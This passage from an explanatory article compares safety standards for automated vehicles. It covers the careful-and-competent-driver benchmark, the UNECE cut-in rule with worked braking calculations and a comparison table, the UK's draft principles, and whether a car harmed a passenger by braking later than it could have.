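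Researchers at Waymo and Delft University of Technology have since published a newer model in *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025). Four of the authors worked for Waymo, which also funded part of the research at Delft, and the paper discloses related patent applications. These commercial interests make independent tests like the one by Olleja and colleagues more valuable, but don't show that the model is wrong.

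### From a simulated driver to a general standard

Regulators have recently moved away from prescribing one simulated driver. The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives countries six months to object, after which the regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement have objected.

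It requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but manufacturers have to explain how they apply that idea. Proposed guidance, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, allows them to use a simulated driver, a list of good driving behaviours or a combination, and doesn't presume that any approach is better. This avoids writing a faulty model into law, but two manufacturers using acceptable methods could reach different verdicts on the same collision.

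Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and at improving road safety overall. The UK government's consultation *Automated vehicles*, published on 17 June 2026, contains ten draft principles, such as obeying traffic laws and responding to hazards early. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The government's 2025 *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gave the second half of 2027 as the target for the detailed legislation.

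The draft contains no reaction times or braking rates. The government also decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, arguing that too few self-driving vehicles are on British roads to show whether they meet one. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete standard for lane keeping systems, under which a careful and competent driver is one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

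### What a machine could have done

Some respondents to the British government's earlier call for evidence thought the human standard was too low for a machine. An automated car doesn't get tired or look at its phone, and it may detect a hazard sooner and brake faster than any person. If a collision counts as unavoidable because a careful human would have crashed, the check ignores actions the car could have taken but a human couldn't.

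The UN regulation concedes the point, since its annex expects that automated systems may be able to prevent some collisions that humans could not. It also contains a separate rule for cut-ins that doesn't mention a human driver. The system must avoid the collision if the other car keeps its speed, has been visibly moving across for at least 0.72 seconds, and

time to collision > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

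where v is the closing speed in metres per second. The time to collision applies at the moment when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The formula corresponds to a car that waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at a constant 6 m/s².

For v = 10, the threshold is 1.18 seconds. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the cars 1.9, the tyre reaches that point 0.725 seconds after the other car has strayed 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. In that time, a 20-metre gap shrinks to 12.75 metres, leaving a time to collision of about 1.28 seconds. This exceeds the threshold, so the system has to avoid a collision that the fixed-delay driver would not avoid. But the rule isn't always stricter. If the other car moved across at half the speed, the rule would apply only to initial gaps of more than about 26 metres, while the fixed-delay driver would still need only 21 metres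 to avoid a collision.

A stricter standard could ignore what a human driver can do. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), which tests how driving software responds to an object inserted into its path, counts a collision as unavoidable only if no constant braking of up to 8 m/s² could have prevented it. Such collisions occurred only when the object appeared half a second ahead, where they made up 22 percent of the samples in one dataset and 28 percent in another. In the worked example, braking immediately at 8 m/s² would avoid the collision if the gap was more than 6.25 metres.

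| Standard | 22-metre gap | 20-metre gap | 12-metre gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-delay driver | Avoidable | Unavoidable | Unavoidable |
| Fuzzy driver | Avoidable | Avoidable | Unavoidable |
| The regulation's cut-in rule | System must avoid it | System must avoid it | Rule doesn't apply |
| Immediate braking at 8 m/s² | Avoidable | Avoidable | Avoidable |

The UK government argues for keeping the standard of a careful and competent human driver. It says such a driver is better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. It adds that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that requirements stricter than those in other countries could delay vehicles that would save lives. The government cites Waymo's research, which found 85 percent fewer serious injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million miles in the United States, but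 acknowledges that other companies' vehicles may not do as well.

The argument about delay is the strongest of these. If a person would otherwise be driving, an automated car that is only as good as a careful driver is already better than most of the drivers it would replace. The claim that a higher standard can't be defined is weaker, because the cut-in rule and the physical braking limit are both precise. No real car could start braking instantly, but regulators could choose a reaction time that good systems have been shown to achieve.

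They would probably have to choose the same delay for every car. If each car were judged against its own best performance, a manufacturer that fitted faster sensors would become responsible for collisions that its competitors could call unavoidable. A common standard also prevents a manufacturer from excusing a collision by pointing to its car's weaknesses, such as an inability to understand a police officer's hand signals.

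None of these reasons applies to the question of whether the car harmed a particular passenger. Suppose she is injured in the cut-in with the 20-metre gap, and the car's records show that it could have started braking after half a second. With the same braking force as the fixed-delay driver, it would have needed a gap of only about 14.5 metres. That driver could not have prevented the collision, but braking after half a second would have left her unhurt, so the car's failure to do so harmed her. The manufacturer can still argue that the car met the legal standard, much as the maker of a table saw can argue that a safer design would have cost too much.
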